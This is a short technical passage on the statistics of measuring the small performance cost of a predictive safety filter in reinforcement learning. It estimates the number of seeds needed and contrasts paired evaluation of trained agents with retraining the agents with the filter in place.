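Small losses still take many runs to measure, however carefully researchers tune. The predictive filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced return by 3.6 percent in simulation. The average half-width in CRAX is 22 percent with five seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 percent between runs. Reducing the uncertainty in the difference to 3.6 percent would then take around 190 runs of each method, or about 30 on the easiest CRAX tasks.

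Testing the same trained agents with the filter on and off takes much less compute, because each agent serves as its own baseline and most of the variation between runs cancels out. But this measures only the performance lost by adding a filter to a finished agent. Measuring how much an agent loses when it learns with the filter from the start still requires the extra training runs.
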